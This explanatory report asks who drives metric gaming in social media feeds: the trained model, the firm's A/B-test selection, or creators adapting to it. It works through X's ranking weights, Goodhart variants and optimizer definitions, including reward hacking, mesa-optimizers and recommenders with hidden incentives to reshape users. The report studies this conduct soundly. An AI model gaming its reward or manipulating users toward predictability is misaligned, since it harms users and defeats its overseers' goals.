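# Who does the optimizing when deployed systems game their metrics: the model, the firm or outside actors

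## Metric gaming in deployed systems and the parties who could be doing it

Metric gaming means raising a measured number in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the goal it stands for. Such a number is called a proxy. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, and hospitals use waiting times as a proxy for good care. Search engines, chatbots, advertising systems and social media feeds now work toward proxies on a very large scale. Sometimes the number rises while the thing it stands for gets worse. The model may have learned to raise the number during training, the company may have kept whichever version of its product scored best, or people outside the company may have worked out what the system rewards.

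The model, the firm and outside actors could each game the metrics of a social media feed. The firm wants users to be glad they visited and to return, and it wants the advertising revenue that follows. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, that these goals are little use for choosing which post to show one person, because nobody has a good way to connect that choice to its long-term effect. Platforms rank by engagement instead because it can be measured immediately for every post. By engagement, he means any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions.

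Engagement is a fair but imperfect proxy for what users want. In *Bridging Systems*, a paper on ranking that builds trust across social divides, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call engagement often effective for selecting what people want, but warn that it can also encourage sensational or addictive material. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes part of the problem to speed, since clicks and views in aggregate mostly reflect quick emotional reactions. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared two of each person's feeds, one of accounts they follow and one that the platform's software selects. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the selected feed than posts that matched them.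 This is direct evidence that the proxy diverges from the goal, but comparing two finished feeds doesn't show which part of the system caused the divergence.

Narayanan recounts that YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether this new proxy tracks satisfaction any better or favors videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards.

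### How a feed chooses what to show

When someone opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts. On X it collects about 1,700, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which examined the code that the company released in 2025. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely that person is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The 2025 version makes 15 such estimates per post. In its notes to a newer release, X (2026) also lists the chances that the user will block or mute the author or report the post.

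The model gets its skill from a training loop, which automatically updates its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to lower prediction error or increase reward. These two targets are easy to confuse, but they train different behavior. Suppose a model predicts a 6 percent chance that a user named Ana will comment on a post. Whether or not she comments, the update adjusts the parameters to make later estimates more accurate. A model trained this way does as well by correctly predicting that Ana won't comment as by correctly predicting that she will. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. A feed that earned a point for every comment would score better when Ana commented, so training would push it toward whatever gets her to comment.

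Engineers then decide what each forecast is worth. The formula, in X's notes, is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

In August 2026, X published the weights it uses to rank posts. According to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), a like counted for 0.5 points, a repost for about 1, a reply for about 5, and copying a post's link for about 20. In an invented example that counts only likes and replies, the model predicts a 20 percent chance that Ana will like a sunset photograph and a 1 percent chance that she will reply, so the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. It predicts a 5 percent chance that she will like a jab at cyclists and a 6 percent chance that she will reply, so the jab scores 0.025 + 0.30 = 0.325 and Ana sees it first. If a reply were worth only as much as a like, the same predictions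 would put the photograph first, by 0.105 to 0.055.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, make the same distinction between predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, and weighting them, which is a judgment by the platform. Platforms revise that judgment often. X's formula gave replies a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in the version it published in August 2026. Narayanan noted in a second essay, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), that Twitter kept the weights in a file apart from the rest of the code because they needed frequent tweaking. Predicted likes and replies are ranking signals, a term for any measured features, such as links, clicks or comments, that a system uses to order content.

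Product teams' main tool is the A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the metrics. A team might raise the reply weight for a small share of users, count how many of them open the app each day, and keep the change if the count goes up. The firm's selection loop consists of repeatedly building variants, testing them and keeping the one with the best metrics. Teams can add guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen even if it improves the main metric. But a test shows only how a change affects the metrics it tracks, and only while it runs. Few tests run long enough to detect effects like the one Narayanan reports at Facebook, where showing more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

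This report uses the term "outside adaptation" for changes that creators, marketers, spammers or users make to their own behavior because of what a system rewards. They can adapt without knowing the system's formula. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes creators shifting toward formats and topics with a reputation for high engagement, which anyone can learn by watching what does well. When a formula is available, people read it. Hutchinson's article, with its advice on what to post, appeared the week after X released the weights. Platforms respond to this adaptation. In July 2026, X began using Grok, its AI model, to identify accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from the program that pays creators, as Hutchinson reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* (2026).

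Last, users choose what to open. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at below 1 percent on most platforms and at a little over 5 percent on TikTok. Users' choices become data for the next round of training, so a change in what creators post, or in what users tolerate, alters the model even if no engineer modifies it.

### Optimization at several levels

An optimizer is a process that searches among options and keeps those that score higher on some measure. By that definition the feed contains several. Ovadya and Thorburn call the arrangement an optimization stack and distinguish four levels, which look like this in the feed:

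| Level | What happens | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Engineers and product teams choose what to predict, set weights and test versions | The company's metrics, such as daily visits |
| Accuracy optimization | Training updates the model's parameters | Smaller prediction error |
| Value optimization | The software scores the candidate posts and shows the top ones | A higher weighted score |
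| Individual behavior | Creators adjust their posts and users choose what to open | Whatever each person is after, such as reach, income or amusement |

Success is measured differently at each level. Training can make the forecasts more accurate while the ranking weights produce a feed that nobody likes, and more accurate forecasts then only produce that feed sooner. Each level also affects the others. The design sets the weights, the ranking favors posts that score well under them, creators make more posts of that kind, and the new posts and reactions go back into training.

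Value optimization is the awkward level for anyone trying to say who did what. Software does the searching, at a speed no person could match, but it searches for exactly what the engineers wrote into the formula. To say that "the model" optimizes for comments, when the model only forecasts them and a hand-set weight does the rest, gives the model credit for somebody's decision. Reinforcement learning changes this. Ovadya and Thorburn note that designers could train the value step itself to maximize the value of what it shows. The search for high-scoring posts would then shape the model's own parameters, and the model might find routes to a high score that no engineer had in mind. (The everyday definition of an optimizer is loose, and researchers have proposed stricter, formal tests.)

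### Rising comments, falling satisfaction

Suppose comments per user rise by a fifth over six months, while the share of surveyed users who say they enjoy the feed falls from 70 to 55 percent.

Perhaps the company had switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward for each comment. The model tried many kinds of post, and quarrels brought the most reward, so training made them more frequent. Nobody at the company chose to favor quarrels, and creators posted much as before. This would be reward hacking, in which a trained model obtains reward in a way its designers did not intend.

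Alternatively, the model may have been an ordinary, accurate forecaster throughout. The product team ran forty tests of weights, buttons and notification settings, each lasting two weeks, and shipped every change that raised the number of comments. Each of these changes lowered user satisfaction by too little to show up in a two-week test, but the losses added up.

It is also possible that neither the model's design nor its weights changed. Creators may have noticed that posts with many replies reached more people, and begun to end their posts with a provocation. The software would then have been ranking worse posts by the same rule.

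All three explanations produce the same two lines on a chart. To tell them apart, someone has to change one part of the system and hold the others fixed. If the model caused the quarrels, restoring last spring's model should reduce them. If the company caused them, restoring the old weights and settings should reduce them. If creators caused them by changing what they post, neither step would help much. Even a successful fix may not reveal the cause. Cutting the weight on replies could reduce creators' incentive to provoke quarrels, even if the company had never changed that weight before.

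Li and Gao ran an experiment of this kind in simulation. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and varied the scoring rule. Re-tuning the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between posts from low-credibility and high-credibility sources, and could widen it. A rule that held posts back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap significantly. In their simulation, then, much of the gap came from people's decision to add all reactions together. How far this carries over to the live platform depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

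Outsiders can rarely do even this much with a live system. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in X's 2025 code where the working feed depended on something missing from the release, such as the models or the actual values of the weights. The code showed which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it weighted most heavily. X later published its weights, which filled part of the gap but did not show what the company had tested and rejected.

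A more basic objection is that the question may be badly put. Narayanan warns against choosing between "the algorithm did it" and "people did it", because he thinks many of these effects emerge from the two together. His main case is Facebook, which in 2018 adopted a formula that counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, and content that stoked division gained reach. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept a high weight on comments. Narayanan suspects that this again favored divisive posts, since some publishers posted them to draw comments, but he says nobody can be sure without more internal documents. Engineers set the weights, a model predicted the comments and publishers supplied the provocative posts, and removing any one of these would probably have reduced the effect.

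The objection is a reason not to name a single culprit, but one can still ask how much the outcome would have changed if one part had been held fixed. The answer may be that both parts were necessary. Attribution in this sense identifies which process produced the divergence between proxy and goal. It does not settle blame, since a company may be responsible for what its creators do to its users even if neither its employees nor its models were optimizing for that result.

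### What the answer changes

The question matters beyond social media because people cite failures like these as early signs of what capable autonomous agents will do. These agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions with little human direction. One might write a program, run it, read the errors and try again. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has argued that feeds built to maximize clicks learn to change their users into more predictable ones. If a trained model did find its own way to raise its metric, and this harmed users, that is evidence about what training toward a proxy does to a system, and it bears directly on agents that learn by reinforcement.

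The product team's forty tests would instead show what an organization does when it picks winners by a metric, which it could do even with a model that had no tendency to pursue anything. The danger with agents would then lie in which versions companies choose to keep. Provocative creators are evidence of how people respond to a reward they can study. An agent could be the system they exploit, or it could help them exploit one. Peter Mick, who writes for people trying to gain reach on X, says he reads every release of X's code with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In early December 2026, Mick told his readers in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that posts which fish for replies might now lose the points for those replies, though he could not confirm that the change was live. Claude was helping Mick, at his request, adapt to X's ranking system.

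## Tests for whether a component is optimizing

A feed's ranking software, product team and content creators all search among options and keep what scores better, so they all fit the loose definition of an optimizer. An investigator needs a test that distinguishes between them to attribute a rise in comments to the model rather than the product team. AI safety researchers have proposed several, mostly to tell whether a trained model is pursuing a goal of its own.

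The simplest test compares the world as it is with a world that lacks the component. By this test, a ranking model is optimizing for comments if users comment far more with it than without it. Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap or a leaky one would, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Without his liver, Filan would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is far higher than it would otherwise be. But it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, because its function is to detoxify chemicals and make proteins.

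The test can also miss real optimizers, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a person acts on her own decision, but a hidden backup would have produced the same act anyway. Suppose a product team increases the number of comments by testing new reply prompts, while an automatic tuning program would make the same changes if the team stopped. Removing the team would leave the number of comments unchanged, even though the team's work caused the increase.

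### Looking inside the component

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses the bottle cap example and classifies systems by their internal structure. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. An image classifier generally fails this test because, although training has made it accurate, it runs no search when it labels a picture.

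One model may involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, which searches for good parameters. If the model it finds also runs a search, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze-running agent that earns reward for reaching doors, which are all red during training. It might learn to head for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it would then navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Once training ends, the agent's actions depend only on what it computes, not on the training objective.

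This definition is hard to apply because someone has to look inside the model and recognize a search. Filan wanted a definition that people could check from a system's workings without running it, but in a later review of his own post he wrote that he knew of none.

Searching internally also differs from having an effect on the world, a distinction Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, drew in *Two senses of optimizer* (2019). A linear program solver finds the values that maximize a formula under given constraints, but its answer doesn't tend to push its surroundings in any direction. A simple reinforcement learner, which only keeps a table of how well each action has worked, does come to push its surroundings in a direction, without any internal search. Skalse complained that arguments about AI risk often switch between the two meanings. The ranking step in a feed is like the solver,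 since it would sort 1,700 candidate posts by score equally well if nobody read them.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a similar line. A selection process tries many options, evaluates each and outputs the best. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and each action changes what it can do next. A/B testing falls somewhere between them because the product team cares mostly about the winning variant, but real users get the losing ones while the test runs. Demski treats a related problem, repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, as control because every trial counts. He also allows that the distinction may apply more to ways of analyzing a system than to systems themselves.

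Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) tests whether a system is optimizing by considering how it responds to disturbance, rather than by looking for an inner mechanism. An optimizing system tends toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. For example, a program computing the square root of two by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error) still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites its current estimate. Billiard balls fail the test because moving one mid-game changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle, also fails because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

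One could disturb a feed in the same way. Suppose the company hides the reply button on half of all posts and comments drop. If comments climb back over the following months, something in the system has been pushing them up, and how they recovered is a clue to which part. The team may have shipped a new prompt, or creators may have put their provocative material in the posts that still allow replies.

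### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned responsiveness into a formal experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy, or rule for turning observations into actions, had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is one, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

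Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, and it lands where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The test then runs as follows.

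1. List the variables (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) and, for each, the rule that produces it.
2. Change one rule, hold the other rules fixed except the one under observation, and see whether that one responds. Repeat for every pair. With the cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1), choosing left now succeeds 70 percent of the time, and a mouse that has had time to learn will switch. It will also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25.
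3. Cut the choice off from its consequences, so that the mouse lands in the same place whatever it chooses. If its policy no longer responds to where the cheese is, then it had been responding because of what its choice could bring about. That makes the choice a decision.
4. Cut each outcome off from whatever it leads to. If position no longer affects getting the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. Its response to the cheese does not depend on any further effect, so the cheese is the goal.

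Each change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has formed a habit, doesn't show why the mouse formed it. The formal guarantee also depends on agents responding optimally to every change. Real product teams don't, and a team that fails to respond may be indifferent to the outcome or may not have noticed the change.

### Why the training process matters

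A thermostat switches on a heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by the causal test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test.

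Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy with frozen parameters generally fails the test, because it behaves as before if the world changes after training. The training process passes, because it would have produced a different policy if the world had been different during training.

The word "generally" allows for models that learned during training how to adapt afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues cite research in which neural networks with memory learned their own optimization algorithms. A system that keeps notes on what worked and acts on them later could pass the causal test without any change to its parameters.

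### The tests applied to the feed

Suppose users tire of quarrels and stop replying to jabs at cyclists. A frozen predictor of clicks and replies still puts the chance that Ana will reply to one at 6 percent. The jab's score stays at 0.325 and the sunset photograph's at 0.15, so Ana still sees the jab first. The ranker is still searching, so it is an optimizer by Hubinger's definition, but it is searching for high forecasts that are now only weakly related to actual replies. Together, the frozen predictor and the ranker fail the causal test for replies.

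If the company now retrains the predictor every day, the forecast for the jab might fall to 1 percent within a week or so. Its score would then drop to 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075, and the photograph would move ahead. What the feed shows would now depend on the effects of its posts, so the predictor, its training and the ranker pass the test as a unit, even though the predictor's parameters are fixed between updates and the ranker only sorts the numbers it receives.

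A component can pass the test for replies without passing it for Ana's tastes, and Stuart Russell's argument about feeds that make users more predictable would require it to pass for tastes. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* proposed an experiment to separate the two. If extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable, would training still select a model that recommends so much of it? The commenter guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, the change in users would be a side effect of pursuing clicks.

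*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) says an incentive is present if some behavior would improve a system's measured performance, and hidden if the system would not learn that behavior even with ample capacity and training. A predictor would score better if Ana became more predictable, so an incentive to make her more predictable is present. It may well stay hidden if each update uses only the error on today's forecasts and nothing credits the model for how today's posts change Ana tomorrow.

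The result of a test can depend on where the system's data comes from. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed training recommenders on the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks, and concluded that such a system would have no incentive to control people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, Everitt among them, found a gap in the argument. If engineers build the user model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations, then a change in how recommendations sway people changes the predicted clicks, which changes what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues accept this as a form of goal-directed influence.

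The product team passes the causal test easily. If a lower reply weight had raised comments, the team would have shipped it. The team's ultimate goal is less obvious, and the fourth step of the mouse experiment can help identify it. Suppose comments stop leading to daily visits. The retrained software will keep favoring posts that draw replies as long as the weight stays the same. A team that wants visits will lower the weight once it finds out, but a team whose bonuses depend on comments may leave it alone because comments have become its goal.

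To test whether a creator who ends every post with a provocation is optimizing for reach, a platform can stop counting replies toward reach and announce the change. A creator who was after reach will drop the provocations, while one who enjoys the arguments will keep them.

### Freezing one component at a time

The full causal test requires control over every rule in the system, which few insiders and no outsiders have. Investigators can apply the same logic more crudely by measuring the proxy and the goal separately, for example as comments per user and the share of surveyed users who enjoy the feed. They then freeze one component, let the others run, and check whether the gap between the two measures keeps growing.

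| Component | How to freeze it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Stop updating its parameters and any memory it keeps | Stale forecasts can lower satisfaction on their own |
| Product team | Ship no new weights, buttons or notification settings | Other teams may go on launching changes |
| Creators | Rank a fixed archive of posts | Users get bored with old posts |

Freezing a component stops it from learning more but keeps what it has already learned, whereas restoring an older version, such as last spring's model, removes what it has learned since. If the gap between the metric and the outcome it is meant to measure stays wide after a freeze but stops growing, continued training was probably widening it.

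A fixed rule can also keep doing damage without adapting. A feed that weights replies heavily shows Ana quarrels every day, and she may enjoy it less each month even if no one changes the software and creators post as they always have. It therefore helps to freeze every component at once and measure how much the harm still grows. Any remaining growth comes from the fixed rules or from events outside the platform. An A/B test of the reply weight can show whether the weight is responsible.

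Filan's hidden backup causes trouble here as well. If the company stops retraining and comments dip, the product team may respond with more aggressive notifications, and the gap will keep growing although training had been driving it. Investigators can guard against this by also running the reverse experiment, in which they freeze everything except one component. Freezing training alone shows whether the gap needs training in order to grow. Freezing everything but training shows whether training can widen it unaided. (Field studies of live platforms, which a later section covers, can usually manage only part of this.)

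### Optimizers inside optimizers

Flint would object to testing individual components. He recommends asking only whether the system as a whole is an optimizing system. A tree grows toward its full size, and sprouts a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but no part of the tree is optimizing the rest. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer, and compares the question to asking whether the planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

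This objection has some force for feeds, because their optimizers are nested. Demski points out that engineers usually get powerful control by putting a search inside the controller, as in a chess program, and often use another search to design the controller. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or death, that trains and constrains a faster inner one, which may be misguided. At a social media company, the threat of bankruptcy constrains the product team, which uses tests to choose the models and weights that determine what the ranker finds.

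Flint grants that some systems divide into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on, such as a robot moving a vase. He also asks how easily one can redirect a system. A tiny change to the robot's memory will make it move the vase somewhere else, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells. A feed is like the robot, because changing one number in the weights file changes which posts the software favors. So even when the optimizing is spread over many parts, it may be possible to find where the target is set and who can reset it.

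When one optimization loop is nested inside another, a test can still give a definite answer if someone can switch one loop off. Krueger and colleagues did this with a model that repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero. The intended solution is to guess zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other less variable on later rounds, which reduces future errors. With ordinary training, the model did not learn this trick. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies in parallel and periodically overwrote the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models now often learned the trick, although the measure of error was the same. In a simulated news feed, the outer loop also produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

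The researchers designed the simulation so that users' interests would shift somewhat anyway, and the outer loop increased that shift. This loop closely resembles a firm's practice of keeping whichever model scores best, so a selection loop may exploit an effect on users that the training loop inside it ignores.

On a live platform, the answer is definite when freezing one component stops the growth, freezing the others makes no difference, and nobody compensates for the freeze. More often several components matter. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that satisfaction falls by 15 points in six months, and that experiments with training and creators give these invented results:

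| What is frozen | Fall in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points |
| Training | 5 points |
| Creators' posts | 3 points |
| Both | 0 points |

Freezing training prevents 10 points of the fall and freezing creators' posts prevents 12, which together exceed the total fall of 15. Training alone causes a fall of 3 points and creators alone cause a fall of 5. The other 7 points appear only when both are running, perhaps because creators write sharper provocations and retraining directs them to readers who will respond. Averaging the results over the two possible orders of freezing assigns 6.5 points to training and 8.5 to creators, but the equal split of the joint 7 points comes from the averaging rule. The experiment supports only the conclusion that there is a large interaction. It would have supported a share for each if the two effects had simply added up.

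The findings also depend on where the investigator draws the boundaries. Kenton and colleagues show that if a model of the system leaves out the real goal, their procedure instead labels whatever leads to it as the goal. An analysis of the feed that omits daily visits could wrongly identify comments as the product team's ultimate goal. The procedure can also merge two agents that share a goal into one.

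They also give the example of reinforcement learners that consist of a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which takes the action that the critic rates highest. In a detailed analysis, the system is two agents with different goals, and in a coarser one it is a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Both analyses are accurate. But treating only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the reward. A company would make much the same mistake about its retrained feed if it argued that nothing in the software is pursuing replies because the predictor only forecasts them and the ranker only sorts posts.

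## How a proxy fails under selection, training and outside adaptation

Freezing parts of a system can show which part widens the gap between a metric and the goal behind it, but it shows less about how the gap opens. The usual starting point for that question is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

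*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator, meaning anyone who chooses by a metric, who accepts only states of the world whose proxy score passes a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. The paper distinguishes four variants, which Garrabrant first described in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Below, U is the proxy and V is the goal.

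### The four variants

In the regressional variant, the proxy U is the goal V plus an error E. Choosing the option with the highest U favors both a high V and a high E, so the winner is predictably worse than its score. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse than the best player, who is only 6'3". Every inexact metric has this problem to some degree.

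The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the assumed relationship was slightly wrong all along, but the error matters only at high values. Suppose enjoyment of a feed follows V = U − U²/20, where U measures replies. While U stays between 0 and 2, the squared term subtracts at most 0.2, so an analyst could easily take replies and enjoyment for the same thing. But enjoyment peaks at U = 10 and is back to zero at U = 20. In other cases a different rule applies beyond some threshold, as when a wind gauge gives low readings above the speed it was built for.

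The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link with the goal. Interesting posts attract replies and please readers, so replies and enjoyment rise together. A pop-up that urges people to reply adds replies without making any post more interesting. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. An intervention can also weaken the link by acting on a cause that the proxy and the goal share, or cut it by holding constant a variable that lies between them.

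*Goodhart Taxonomy* tests for this variant by asking whether the failure goes away when one looks for cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it. On a feed, an analyst could compare posts that drew many replies unprompted with posts that drew as many after the pop-up. If readers enjoy only the unprompted ones, the failure is causal.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goal. In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards that party for raising the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A platform that pays creators by engagement takes the same risk.

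Adversarial misalignment can occur without payment if an outsider knows what the regulator will select for. Suppose a post's score is U = V + X, where V is how well the post serves the platform's goal and X is a feature that raises the score without serving that goal. A spammer with a separate goal W picks posts for which W × X is high. If X averages zero, W × X is uncorrelated with W across all posts. But the platform promotes posts with a high U, which tend to have a positive X, and among those posts the spammer's choices serve W.

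Each variant has an optimizer that one would suspect first.

| Variant | Typical optimizer | Observable sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The firm's selection loop | The winner gains less on the goal than on the proxy, and part of its lead vanishes in a retest | Retest on new users, or find a proxy more closely tied to the goal |
| Extremal | The training loop | The goal rises with the proxy at first and then falls | Accept a high score but not an extreme one, and collect new data at high scores |
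| Causal | A product team that changes what produces the metric | Naturally high scores go with a good outcome, but manufactured ones don't | Check by experiment that raising the proxy raises the goal |
| Adversarial | Creators, spammers and marketers | The proxy gets worse after people learn what it rewards | Keep the signal secret, change it, or stop paying for it |

### Why the variant does not identify the optimizer

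The table's second column is only a first guess. A product team can cause an extremal failure by raising the reply weight until arguments fill the feed. It can also cause a regressional failure by trusting a test result that was good by chance. A model rewarded for each comment could cause a causal failure if it learned where to place the pop-up. Creators who copy a post that went viral by chance are selecting on noise, as the product team does when it trusts a lucky test result.

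*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, raises the more basic problem that the taxonomy defines its categories in different terms. The regressional and extremal variants, and perhaps the causal one, have statistical definitions, while the adversarial variant is defined by the presence of agents. This makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post's author had largely accepted this, doubting that a single formalism could do better. Manheim replied that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His paper with Garrabrant had already described adversaries as working through the other three variants. The creator who ends every post with a provocation and the team with the pop-up are both manipulating the metric.

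The adversarial label therefore describes who caused a failure, while the other three describe how it happened. An investigator needs both findings and can't infer one from the other. Calling a fall in satisfaction "adversarial" assumes that creators caused it and is not evidence that they did. Similarly, a comparison can show that manufactured replies bring no enjoyment without showing whether the team, the model or the creators manufactured them.

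The same post also objects that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. A numerical example shows how far this is right.

### The best of twenty variants

A product team builds 20 versions of a feature and ships the one with the highest measured score. Each version's true value V and its error E are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

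1. U = V + E has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41.
2. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the winner's expected U is 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64.
3. For independent normal variables with mean zero, the expected goal at a given proxy score is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = u/2

The winner's expected V is therefore about 1.32. A team that could see V directly would have picked a version worth 1.87 on average.

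*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that people often lump together as the winner's curse. The winner's score overstates its own value by 2.64 − 1.32 = 1.32, but overstates the value of the best version by only 2.64 − 1.87 = 0.77. The difference, 0.55, is the regret, which is the value the team loses by not shipping the best version. Discounting the winner's score makes the forecast more accurate but leaves the regret unchanged, because the team still ships the same version.

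The error, E, comes from sampling noise and lasting mismatch. Sampling noise depends on which users happened to be in each group. Lasting mismatch is a real effect on the proxy that doesn't advance the goal, such as a pop-up that reliably produces replies nobody enjoys reading. If each accounts for half of E's variance, each adds about 0.66 to the winner's score.

| | True value | Lasting mismatch | Sampling noise | Measured score |
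|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 2.64 |
| Retest on new users | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.98 |

The drop from 2.64 to 1.98 came from luck in the first score, so it isn't evidence that anything exploited the metric. The remaining 0.66 of mismatch is metric gaming, even if nobody on the team designed a version to game the metric. It arose because the selection loop kept the version with the highest score. Further retests won't remove or reveal this mismatch, since they measure the proxy again. To detect it, the team has to measure the goal separately, for example with a survey.

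Larger tests don't reduce the mismatch either. With four times as many users per version, the noise in the winner's score would fall to about 0.18 and its true value would rise to about 1.46. The mismatch would grow slightly, to 0.73, because a more precise test is also better at selecting effects that reliably raise the score without adding true value.

In this example the team still gains 1.32 on the goal, and a higher score always predicts a higher V. The simple regressional case therefore can't explain a feed where comments rise while satisfaction falls. There must be another cause, such as changes that raise comments by making the feed worse.

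This only partly supports the forum post's objection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proved that with normal variables, the correlation between proxy and goal among the options above a cutoff shrinks toward zero as the cutoff rises. The regularity collapses, but the goal keeps improving, so the paper calls this case benign.

In their other main case, the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are rare but not vanishingly so. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good option. In their example, the largest errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting harder drives the expected goal toward its minimum. They call this the strong form. It requires no adversary and no intervention, so a team that only picks the top-scoring options could make its product worse if its metric had errors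 of this kind.

### Separating noise from mismatch in real experiments

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put both sources of error into one formula, which they applied to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system at Google. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term goal:

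quality = (correlation of true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The numerator reflects lasting mismatch and doesn't depend on the size of the experiment, but the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users. In the best-of-20 example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.82 and the noise ratio is one third, so the quality is 0.82/1.15 ≈ 0.71. Multiplying that by 1.87 again gives the winner's expected value of 1.32.

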